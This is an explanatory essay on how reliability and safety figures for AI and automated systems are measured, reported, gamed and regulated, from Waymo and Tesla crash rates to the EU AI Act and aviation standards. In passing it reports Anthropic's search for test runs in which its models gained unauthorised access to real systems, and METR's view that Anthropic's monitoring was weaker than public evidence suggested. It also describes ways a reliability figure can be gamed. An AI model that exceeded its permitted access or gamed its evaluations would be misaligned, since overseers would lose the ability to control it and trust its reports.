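A car can have an excellent crash record and still handle one situation badly every time. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 cars after low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. In December 2025, it recalled software again because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. Austin's school district had recorded at least 19 such cases that school year, some after Waymo had updated the software to address the problem.

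Injury crashes per million miles are a poor way to find this kind of fault. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once every 100,000 miles, drives past it illegally one time in ten, and hits a child in one in 1,000 of those illegal passes. That adds 0.001 injury crashes per million miles to Waymo's rate of 0.67, which is far too little to notice. Testers could discover the 10% failure rate by staging a few dozen encounters with stopped school buses. Encounters are the right unit of exposure here because they show how often the car fails when the danger arises.

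The comparison misses some faults. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handled construction sites. According to the Arizona report, federal data contained no Phoenix crashes related to freeway construction. Neither the crash data nor the surface-street benchmark would have revealed the problem, though it was serious enough for Waymo to pause the service.

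Average crash rates don't show whether a car should have driven differently in a particular crash. A Waymo car struck a child outside a school in Santa Monica after braking from about 17 to 6 miles an hour, and the child reported minor injuries, according to *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026), a reposted news article. The National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation. Waymo's statistics count a crash like this as one pedestrian injury. Waymo had seven of these by June 2026, and human drivers would have had 93. That comparison favours Waymo, but investigators also want to know whether the car should have been driving more slowly near a school.

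Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that combined safety figures can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases, Infobae reports. The criticism is fair if a company uses its average to dismiss a specific fault. But Waymo's cars can need a recall for such a fault and still injure far fewer people than human drivers do.

### Tesla's miles per collision

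Tesla publishes a similar-looking comparison for FSD (Supervised), which drives the car while a person watches, ready to take over. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), Tesla reports about 1.5 million miles per minor collision away from highways, compared with 0.23 million for a US benchmark. It concludes that the system is about seven times safer than an average driver.

These figures convert to 0.67 and 4.3 minor collisions per million miles. The first matches Waymo's injury crash rate only by coincidence, since it counts minor collisions rather than injury crashes.

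| | Waymo | Tesla FSD (Supervised) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for driving | The software | A human, assisted by the software |
| Miles counted | Surface streets in five US areas | Non-highway roads worldwide |
| Failures counted | Injuries, airbag deployments, serious injuries | Major and minor collisions |
| Human comparison | Drivers in the same areas, weighted by location | A US average |

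The human supervisor makes the greatest difference. If the software made a mistake that would cause a collision once every 50,000 miles, and the driver prevented 29 out of 30 of these collisions, the car would have one every 1.5 million miles, the rate Tesla reports. Without the driver, it would have one every 50,000 miles, more than four times the human benchmark rate. A system that almost never needs help could also produce Tesla's figure, because the figure measures the driver and software together. Together they could become less safe if drivers grew bored and stopped paying attention.

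Drivers also choose when to switch the system on. If they use it in good weather and drive themselves through difficult junctions, its miles will be easier than average. A fairer test would compare similar drivers in the same cars on the same roads, with and without the system. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* also recommends recording interventions and near misses, because collision counts leave out most of the errors that drivers had to correct.

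Miles per collision can also make improvements hard to compare. Going from 0.23 to 0.46 million miles per collision prevents about 2.2 collisions per million miles, while going from 1.5 to 3 million prevents only 0.33, even though it adds far more miles between collisions. Waymo therefore reports crashes per million miles, which shows directly how many crashes a change would prevent.

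## How to report and validate a reliability figure

Tesla's miles per collision are hard to interpret without knowing how Tesla counted them, and other reliability figures need similar explanation. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a study of how to build critical software, recommends that developers specify which properties they claim, in what environment and at what level.

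| What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Required service | A chatbot that issues refunds has more ways to fail than one that only answers questions |
| Failures counted, and their severity | Otherwise a misspelt name may count the same as a lost payment |
| Unit of exposure | An error rate of 1% per response can mean that most users see an error every week |
| Operational profile | The same model may fail on 1% of one person's tasks and 11% of another's |
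| Configuration | A new model, prompt or tool can change the failure rate |
| Oracle and its error rates | A judge that misses half of the failures halves the measured rate |
| Numbers of tests and failures | A result of "no failures" is weak evidence after 50 tests and much stronger after 300,000 |
| Upper confidence bound | The true rate may be well above the measured one |
| Threat model, if the claim covers attacks | A system that resists a weak attacker may not resist a strong one |
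| Period of validity | Users and their tasks change even when the system doesn't |
| Triggers for retesting | Customers need to know which changes cancel the claim |

Pan and colleagues use similar headings for what they call a reliability case and recommend writing one before giving a system more autonomy. As a rule of thumb, the National Research Council suggests that reviewing the evidence should cost at most a tenth as much as assembling it, since otherwise few outsiders will check it.

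### An example of a complete claim

Xingyu Zhao describes a customer service model that answers questions about bills. It can read a summary of the customer's account and recommend handing the case to a person, but it can't change the account. The company will accept the model for billing disputes only if the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a severe failure per conversation is below 2.5%.

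- The unit is a conversation about one new billing dispute. The company decides beforehand how to score each way it can end, such as a handover or the customer giving up.
- A severe failure is one graded 3 or higher on the company's severity scale. Examples are materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account information and a false report that the dispute is resolved. An awkward sentence would not count.
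- The probability is an average over the operational profile, the mix of disputes that this company's customers bring.
- Requiring the 95% upper confidence bound to be below 2.5% means that a model with a true rate of 2.5% or more would pass at most 5% of the time. "One-sided" means that the company sets no lower limit, since it doesn't mind if the model is better than expected.
- The claim applies to one version of the service, for a stated period and within stated limits on changes.

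Suppose the test gives an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%. The estimate meets the 2.5% requirement but the bound doesn't, so the company should not accept the model. As Zhao points out, this result does not prove that the true rate is above 2.5%.

Twelve severe failures in 667 independent conversations would give roughly these figures. With 27 failures in 1,500 conversations, the estimate would still be 1.8%, but the upper bound would be just under 2.5% and the model would pass. All 1,500 conversations would have to be new, because extending the first test would give the model a second chance to pass.

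### Rewriting "99.9% accurate"

Suppose a vendor sells software that reads electricity meters from customers' photographs and advertises it as "99.9% accurate". The full claim, with invented numbers, might look like this.

| Item | Claim (all details invented) |
|---|---|
| Required service | Read the number on a household meter from a photo, or ask for another photo |
| Failures counted | Wrong readings that change the bill by more than $20 |
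| Unit of exposure | One photo |
| Operational profile | Random sample of photos sent by one power company's customers from March to May 2027, one per household |
| Configuration | Version 4.2, with the image filter and settings used on 1 June 2027 |
| Oracle | Two outside meter readers per photo; they caught 98 of 100 planted errors and raised no false alarms on 400 correct readings |
| Tests and failures | 6,000 photos, 6 failures |
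| Upper bound (95% confidence) | 0.2% |
| Other outcomes | 30 smaller misreadings and 240 requests for another photo |
| Threat model | None; the test did not include customers who edit photos to lower their bills |
| Valid until | 31 May 2028 |
| Retest if | The vendor changes the model, or a new type of meter exceeds 2% of photos |

The vendor's 99.9% figure is correct if only the six expensive mistakes count as failures. But the software read 95.4% of the photos correctly on the first attempt, and that figure may matter more to a company that answers calls from annoyed customers.

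An advertisement has no room for the whole table, but it could say: "In 6,000 customers' photos, version 4.2 made six errors of more than $20. We are 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 500." The vendor could publish the table for anyone who wants to check.

### How low the failure rate needs to be

Zhao chose the 2.5% limit only as an illustration. A real limit depends on how often people use the system, how much harm a failure does and whether someone can correct it in time. Let N be the number of uses a year and p the failure rate. Let r be the share of failures that someone corrects before they do harm, and h the chance that an uncorrected failure causes the harm in question. Then

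expected harms per year = N × p × (1 − r) × h.

If H is the largest acceptable number of harms a year, the failure rate must satisfy

p ≤ H / (N × (1 − r) × h).

Suppose a group of hospitals wants an AI system to turn doctors' dictated orders into prescriptions. It handles 500,000 orders a year. A failure is a wrong drug or a dangerous dose. Pharmacists catch 90% of these, and one in 20 of the rest seriously injures a patient. The hospitals will accept at most one serious injury in ten years, so H is 0.1 and

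p ≤ 0.1 / (500,000 × 0.1 × 0.05) = 1 in 25,000.

An accuracy of 99.9% would be 25 times too low, and would lead to 2.5 serious injuries a year.

The limit depends heavily on the pharmacists.

| Share of failures that pharmacists catch | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean tests needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 2,500 | 7,500 |
| 90% | 1 in 25,000 | 75,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 125,000 | 375,000 |

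The hospitals therefore have to measure the pharmacists' catch rate on the AI's mistakes, which may be harder to spot than a tired typist's. The National Research Council recommends that if a system is dependable only when people act in a certain way, the evidence should include the probability that they do. If the pharmacists catch 90 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate could be as low as about 83%, and the AI's acceptable failure rate would then be about 1 in 43,000.

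Choosing H is a value judgement, but current practice is a useful comparison. If the staff who now type up the orders make a dangerous mistake once in 5,000 orders, and pharmacists catch 90% of those mistakes too, the hospitals can expect one serious injury every two years. A limit of one every ten years would be a large improvement.

A weakness of the formula is that it treats 100 injuries in one night the same as one injury a year for a century. A bad update could affect all the hospitals at once, so they might also limit how many orders a new version can process before someone checks the results.

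Severity also affects how strong the evidence should be. Kaur derives the required strength from how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The evidence must then reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100. If an unsafe model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and a safe one to 0.5%, the regulator needs 915 prompts with no harmful answers. If both rates are 100 times lower, it needs about 92,000.

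### Testing before release

The hospitals should write down the definition of failure, the number of tests, the judges and the pass mark before seeing any results. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends calculating the sample size in advance for studies that compare systems. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), the researchers chose the main test conditions, the primary AI judge and the formula for error bars before collecting data, and identified which analyses they added later.

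The plan should also give a good system a fair chance of passing. Suppose the AI's true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, a quarter of the highest rate the hospitals can accept. It would still have a 53% chance of failing a test that required 75,000 orders without a failure. A test of 157,500 orders that allowed up to two failures would give the same 95% confidence, and this system would have a 79% chance of passing it.

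The test cases should be recent orders that the developer has never seen, drawn at random from all the hospitals. Public test sets can differ greatly from real use. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real chatbot queries. On a scale based on shared words, the harmful prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. Kaur acknowledges that the harmful prompts may still resemble what attackers write, but they are a poor sample of ordinary use.

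Someone other than the developer should judge the results, preferably without knowing whether the AI or a typist produced each prescription. At one minute per order, judging 157,500 orders would take about 2,600 hours, but that is better than learning the failure rate from errors that reach patients.

The hospitals then need to audit the judges by planting errors and having other experts recheck a sample of approved prescriptions. They should also check that no cases are missing. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes using an AI agent to search for test runs in which its models might have had internet access. The search found three incidents of unauthorised access to real systems among about 141,000 transcripts, but it missed another set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic noticed the omission only while preparing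 data for METR, an outside evaluator.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial filter flagged, and found no other incidents as serious as the four already known. The scan also found those four again, which is encouraging, but a scan that catches only 47% of incidents would have a 5% chance of finding all four.

The last step before release is a trial in shadow mode, in which the AI processes live orders alongside the typists but nobody acts on its output. Experts examine every order on which the AI and the typist disagree, plus a random sample of those on which they agree, since both may mishear the same mumbled drug name. A month would cover about 42,000 orders and could reveal problems that recordings miss, such as lost connections or long delays on busy nights. The trial can't show how pharmacists will behave once they rely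 on the AI.

### Release in stages and withdrawal

Pan and colleagues recommend limiting early use to tasks that a person confirms, and holding back irreversible actions until the controls have worked in practice. The hospitals could begin with one ward, where a pharmacist confirms every order and a second pharmacist rechecks a sample. This would limit the harm from any failure the tests missed, and would show whether pharmacists still catch 90% of the AI's mistakes after a few weeks.

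Before the system goes live, the hospitals should also decide what would make them withdraw it. Otherwise they may explain away each failure as it occurs. They could suspend it if they find four or more dangerous errors in any block of 25,000 orders, including those that pharmacists catch.

| True failure rate | Chance of suspension per 25,000 orders |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 25,000 (the limit) | 1.9% |
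| 1 in 2,500 | 99% |

The rule would catch a tenfold deterioration within about 18 days but could miss a doubling for a long time. The threshold also depends on the hospitals finding every dangerous error. If they find only half, it needs to be lower. A single death might justify an immediate suspension whatever the count.

The hospitals can suspend the system only if they have something to replace it, so they need to keep enough typists and practise switching back.

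For agents that act by themselves, counting failures afterwards may be too late to prevent harm. Pan and colleagues recommend passing every proposed action with outside effects through a separate checkpoint that the agent can't disable. The response should scale with the risk, from extra logging to a pause, a request for human confirmation or complete isolation. Operators can judge these controls by the share of unsafe actions they stop in time, how long they take to contain a failure, and how many false alarms they raise.

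### How current reports measure up

Most published evaluation results lack information needed to repeat them. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, analysed about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They looked for a few basic settings, such as the temperature and maximum output length, and, for agents, the evaluation plan and its limits. At least one of these items was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method.

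Developers' own reports omitted the most settings. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outside party had published results for the same model on the same benchmark. The outside parties' records included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' included none.

Outside checks were also rare, since only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs. Of 181 groups of results that several organisations had reported, 52% contained results that differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for sample size.

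The audit may exaggerate the problem somewhat. Its database draws on leaderboards, standard testing tools and contributions from volunteers, so a setting described only in a developer's PDF could appear as missing. A missing temperature setting also matters less for a model that doesn't let users change it. But the audit's standard was low, because a result could include every basic setting and still lack an operational profile or a confidence bound.

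Kaur checked nine documents about leading models and found similar gaps in safety reporting. Anthropic's September 2026 system card is a better example because it gives both the number of successful attacks and the number of runs.

For the most serious risks, developers often use words instead of rates. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has headings such as "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" and "Expected harm from known misalignment is low". Misalignment here means a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Readers can't test "very unlikely" as they could test a rate of 1 in 25,000. But a precise number would probably be worse, because nobody has enough relevant trials to support one. When a harm is too rare for tests to rule out, Kaur recommends that developers say so and identify the other evidence they rely on.

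### Gaming the figure

A company that has to meet a reliability target can sometimes improve its figure without improving the system. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 conversations and fails on 1% of the 900 easy ones and 20% of the 100 hard ones, for an overall failure rate of 2.9%. If it hands all the hard ones to staff, its failure rate on the conversations it completes drops to 1%. Customers may be better off, but the agent hasn't improved. Publishing the share of conversations handed to staff alongside the failure rate lets readers see the change.

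Refusals create the same problem in safety tests. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. It could score well on a test that counts refusals while failing to direct anyone to help. Anthropic recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones.

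Severity grades can also be manipulated. In Zhao's example, regrading a third of the severe failures from 3 to 2 would cut the estimated rate from 1.8% to 1.2%. A company can guard against this by using outside judges who don't know how close the total is to the limit.

A developer can also make a security figure look better by using a weak attacker. Kaur therefore recommends trying the same attack on a model known to have the weakness it targets. Suppose the attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed attack on a new model then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the attack instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failure cuts those odds by only a third. Kaur found that laboratories often build suitable comparison models but almost never report how the attack performed on them.

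### What outside reviewers can see

An outside review can catch some of these problems, but its value depends on what the reviewers can see and publish. In October 2026, three reviewers at METR assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They considered Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

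They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could assess its arguments but not rerun its tests. That version included examples missing from the public one, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after its feedback but kept their conclusions. Even an unused veto is a problem, because if developers can block unfavourable reviews, the published ones may be more favourable than the full set, and readers can't tell how many were blocked.

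METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered a different section of the same report. The review drew on extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

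A reviewer can usefully check an ordinary reliability figure with less access. The developer would need to provide the complete list of test cases and outcomes and let the reviewer choose which to recheck. If the reviewer rechecks 300 randomly chosen passes and finds no missed failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the share of passes that are missed failures. A sample of 300 is enough to check that the meter software reads 95.4% of photos correctly, but far too small to check a limit of 1 in 25,000 for the hospitals' prescriptions.

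## What regulators and standards require

Most of the rules that apply to AI require companies to measure and disclose performance, but few set a number that a system must reach.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications and AI safety components in products like lifts. The main accuracy rule, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The provider, usually the developer, must declare the accuracy level and the metric in the instructions for use.

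Article 13 also requires the instructions to cover the accuracy users can expect and any known circumstances that could affect it. Article 9 requires testing before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance.

| Part of a reliability claim | What the Act requires | What these rules leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Declare the level and the metric | Which metric to use and how high the score must be |
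| Test data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data (Article 10) | How closely the data must match actual use |
| Pass mark | Set a probabilistic threshold before testing | The threshold, the number of tests and the confidence level |
| Attacks | Take measures against adversarial examples, where appropriate | What kind of attacker to assume and how many attempts to allow |
| Changes | List any changes planned at the first assessment | How many tests to repeat after each change |

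Suppose two companies sell software that screens job applications. In testing, the first product got 19 of 20 applications right, and the second got 19,000 of 20,000 right. Both companies could declare an accuracy of 95%, but the upper 95% confidence bound on the error rate is about 22% for the first product and 5.3% for the second.

Recital 74, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, ties the appropriate level of accuracy to the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, because a single minimum would make little sense for products as different as recruitment software and lift controls. One weakness is that the provider makes the first judgement of what is appropriate, and for most uses outside regulated products it also assesses its own compliance. The state of the art may also be too low. If every available system misses 20% of the cases it should catch, a new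 one that does the same matches its rivals but may still be unfit for the job.

EU law sets numerical limits for simpler devices. A household cold-water meter, for example, may be off by no more than 2% at normal flow rates. Regulators can set that limit because everyone agrees what a litre is and how to measure one. The AI Act asks the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for AI systems.

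### Missing standards and later dates

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply much of the missing detail. If a provider follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the provider meets the corresponding legal requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

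The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, appeared in October 2026 and covers quality management. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), following it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, the Act's rule on quality management systems. The presumption doesn't extend to Article 15, which covers accuracy, and a company with good quality management can still sell an inaccurate product.

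The accuracy and robustness standards are further behind. The German standards body DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for its national projects on both accuracy (project page, *AI trustworthiness framework*) and robustness. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the accuracy standard will contain terminology, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector, so it is more likely to govern how companies choose and report a metric than to set a maximum error rate for, say, recruitment software.

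*prEN 18282*, a cybersecurity standard that covers adversarial examples, is closer to completion. According to iTeh Standards, the draft went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027. The standard is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a security measure achieves its goal.

These committees will decide much of what "appropriate" means in practice, so it matters who can follow their work. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

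Because of these delays, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements from their general starting date of 2 August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Until those dates, the Act doesn't oblige providers of these systems to declare an accuracy figure.

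If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling that type and model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives providers a reason to avoid significantly changing an old design, even when doing so would make the system more accurate.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them, so it can ask for evidence about a particular product and use. Its most detailed advice on AI is a January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which includes an appendix on performance validation. The draft is non-binding and marked "Not for Implementation". In a guidance agenda, the FDA put the final version on its B-list, for documents it will publish as resources permit.

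According to *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick, under the draft manufacturers should provide objective evidence that a device performs predictably and reliably for its intended use. They should also have a strategy for detecting and correcting changes in performance after release, including changes in the data the device receives.

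The metrics the FDA mentions include AUROC, which Epic reported for its sepsis model. A hospital can't judge from AUROC alone how useful the alerts will be, because that also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a device catches 90% of patients with a disease and wrongly flags 10% of those without it. If 20% of patients have the disease, 69% of alerts are correct, but if 1% have it, only about 8% are, although the AUROC may be the same.

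The rules on planned changes are more developed. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates and how it will test them. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a change to an approved device usually requires another submission, but a change that follows the plan does not, as long as the device remains safe and effective. The FDA's final guidance on these plans for AI devices, published in August 2025, is also non-binding. Ballard Spahr (2025), another law firm, stresses that manufacturers must carry out the changes exactly as planned.

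The value of such a plan depends on its pass mark. Suppose software catches 92% of strokes on brain scans, and the plan lets each update be up to one percentage point worse than the version it replaces. After six updates, the software could catch only 86%. A fixed minimum of 90% would prevent this.

The plan must also allow for chance. If the manufacturer tests each update on 500 new stroke scans and releases it when it catches at least 450, a version with a true detection rate of exactly 90% would pass slightly more than half the time. Raising the pass mark to 462 would cut its chance of passing to about 4%.

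### Functional safety standards

IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, sets reliability targets for safety functions. These targets also apply to software that carries out the functions. But Ladkin and Littlewood point out that the standard recommends development methods and doesn't require anyone to demonstrate that the software meets its target. They knew of very few cases in which developers had adequately demonstrated the software's reliability to assessors, although they think this should be routine.

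An annex to the standard offers a statistical method for existing software. Daniels and Tudor (2022) reproduce its table in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. The table requires 300,000 demands without a failure to support SIL 4, the highest level, at 95% confidence. By the rule of three, that many failure-free demands show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, the strict end of the SIL 4 range. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the lenient end, takes only 30,000.

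Ladkin and Littlewood warn against relying on the number of failure-free hours alone. In one of their scenarios, a client has records of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use it at SIL 3, which nominally requires 30 million. But the system's behaviour can depend on everything that has happened since startup, and two runs rarely have the same history, so the client can't show that future runs will resemble past ones. An AI agent that works for weeks without a restart has the same problem.

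The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 predates modern machine learning. It lists artificial intelligence as a technique for correcting faults, and recommends against it at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 and above. A 2024 technical report from ISO and IEC, *Functional safety and AI systems*, sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop the first class under existing safety standards. The second class needs additional methods, which engineers can identify, and no known set of methods is sufficient for the third. The report sets no requirements. A fuller specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still in development in July 2026, according to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

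The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains why the older methods work poorly for learned components. In ordinary software, engineers write down what each part should do and check the code against it. A learned component's specification is effectively its data, which can never include every possible input. Formal proofs don't scale to large networks, so engineers have to rely on testing.

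Restricting a system to certain conditions helps only if the system can detect when it is outside them. A driver assistance system might be approved for freeways in clear weather and use a camera to check for fog. If a learned model interprets the camera images, it will sometimes miss the fog, and the system will keep operating in conditions that its reliability figure doesn't cover.

### Why aviation grades the development of software

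Aviation regulators set a numerical limit for catastrophic failures, but they don't ask developers to show that software meets it. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, each program gets a level from A to E according to how serious its failure could be. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives for planning, reviews, testing and other work, while Level D has 26 and Level E has none.

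As Daniels and Tudor note, DO-178C warns that a software level does not imply a failure rate. The standard also states that the available methods of predicting software reliability did not give trustworthy results. Nor can the rate be measured directly, because aviation's limit is far too low to test.

Daniels and Tudor defend this approach and argue that failure statistics for software are often misleading. In one of their examples, a program works correctly 65,535 times and then fails because the counter tracking its runs returns to zero. Just before that failure, the rule of three would have put its failure rate below about 1 in 22,000. As advocates of statistical testing could point out, the calculation is invalid here because the counter carries information from one run to the next, but testers may not know that such a counter exists.

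The safety record is a stronger argument. Daniels and Tudor report that no airliner had been destroyed in passenger service because software developed under DO-178B or its successor failed to meet its requirements. Where software contributed to accidents, the requirements were unsafe. In 1993, an Airbus A320 overran the runway in Warsaw, partly because its software waited for weight on both main landing gear legs before deploying the ground spoilers and reverse thrust. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software also did what its requirements specified, so testing either program against its requirements would have found no failure.

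Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that good development practice gives far less assurance than such systems need, because it doesn't show how reliable the finished product is. Daniels and Tudor answer that nearly 30 years of safe service since then have given more reason to trust it. But service history is the kind of evidence they distrust when a vendor offers it for a single program. This history also comes from conventional software, and the same practices might not work as well for a new kind of software.

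According to Daniels and Tudor, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) told a meeting that it would not accept development rigour as the only protection against a shared error that disables all flight controls. They object that EASA based this position on a draft it never formally issued.

### Rigour or measurement for AI

The reasons for grading how AI is developed are similar to those for grading how conventional software is developed. Even when a failure rate is too low to measure by testing, regulators can require developers to document their data, freeze the version they tested and investigate every failure.

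The argument against omitting failure rates for neural networks is that the methods behind DO-178C reveal much less about them than about conventional software. At the higher levels, developers must show that their tests exercise all the code. In a neural network, a short piece of code multiplies the inputs by the learned weights, and a single image can run every line of it. Complete coverage is therefore almost no evidence that the network can recognise a runway in rain. Learned components also tend to fail often enough for testers to measure the rate, so there is less reason to omit it.

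The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning describes "learning assurance", which extends development rigour to data and training. Under this approach, developers define the conditions in which a component will operate, show that their data cover those conditions, and provide evidence that the component's performance carries over to new inputs. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety recommends starting with lower-risk uses. It also distinguishes systems that stop learning before release from those that continue learning in service. For the second group, a figure measured before release can quickly go out of date.

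The AI Act leaves aircraft mainly to aviation law. The Digital Omnibus expands the list of aviation rules in which the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account.

Engineers can also use measured failure rates for one part of an aircraft and rigorous verification for another. Suppose a landing system is allowed at most one catastrophic failure in a billion landings, and tests show that its learned runway detector fails less than once in 10,000. A separate monitor would then have to catch all but 1 in 100,000 of the detector's failures. Testing the monitor to that standard would take 300,000 detector failures, which would take about three billion landings to occur naturally. Engineers would need to create failures artificially, or make the monitor simple enough to verify by conventional methods.

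### Measurement guidance from NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance on evaluating AI. Its 2023 *AI Risk Management Framework* defines reliability in essentially the same way as Electropedia. The framework asks organisations to demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable, and to document how far the results apply beyond the conditions in which the system was developed. It leaves organisations to decide how much risk is acceptable.

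NIST's more recent work is about how to run and analyse tests. A January 2026 draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The statistical paper by Keller and colleagues separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. This distinction also helps in interpreting Article 13 of the AI Act, which refers to the accuracy that users can expect. That is closer to accuracy on similar questions in general, so a provider that declares only its score on a fixed benchmark may not have told users what accuracy to expect.

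### Advertising law and the Workado case

Advertising law can apply to accuracy claims that no safety rule covers. The American company Workado sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that independent testing had found the tool was only 53% accurate on general-purpose text.

According to the FTC, the model behind Workado's detector had been trained to classify academic writing, but Workado told customers that the training material also included blog posts and Wikipedia entries. A detector might do well on student essays and still be almost useless for checking product reviews.

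The FTC's final order of August 2025 bars Workado from making claims about the tool's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence. It doesn't set a minimum accuracy, so the company could lawfully sell a detector that is right 53% of the time if it described the product honestly. The Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies likewise regulated what the company could claim.

Cases like these discourage vendors from publishing unsupported numbers, but they can also encourage a cautious vendor to publish no number and just call its product "highly accurate". The AI Act would remove that option for high-risk systems by requiring a declared figure.

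### Outside audits

Six US companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to the Reuters article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Whether the auditors examine reliability figures will probably depend on those standards and on what each company hires them to check.

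An audit of internal controls could confirm that a company has a procedure for recording failures and follows it, without establishing how often its models fail. To check a failure rate, the auditors would need access to the test cases and results, as any other outside reviewer would.
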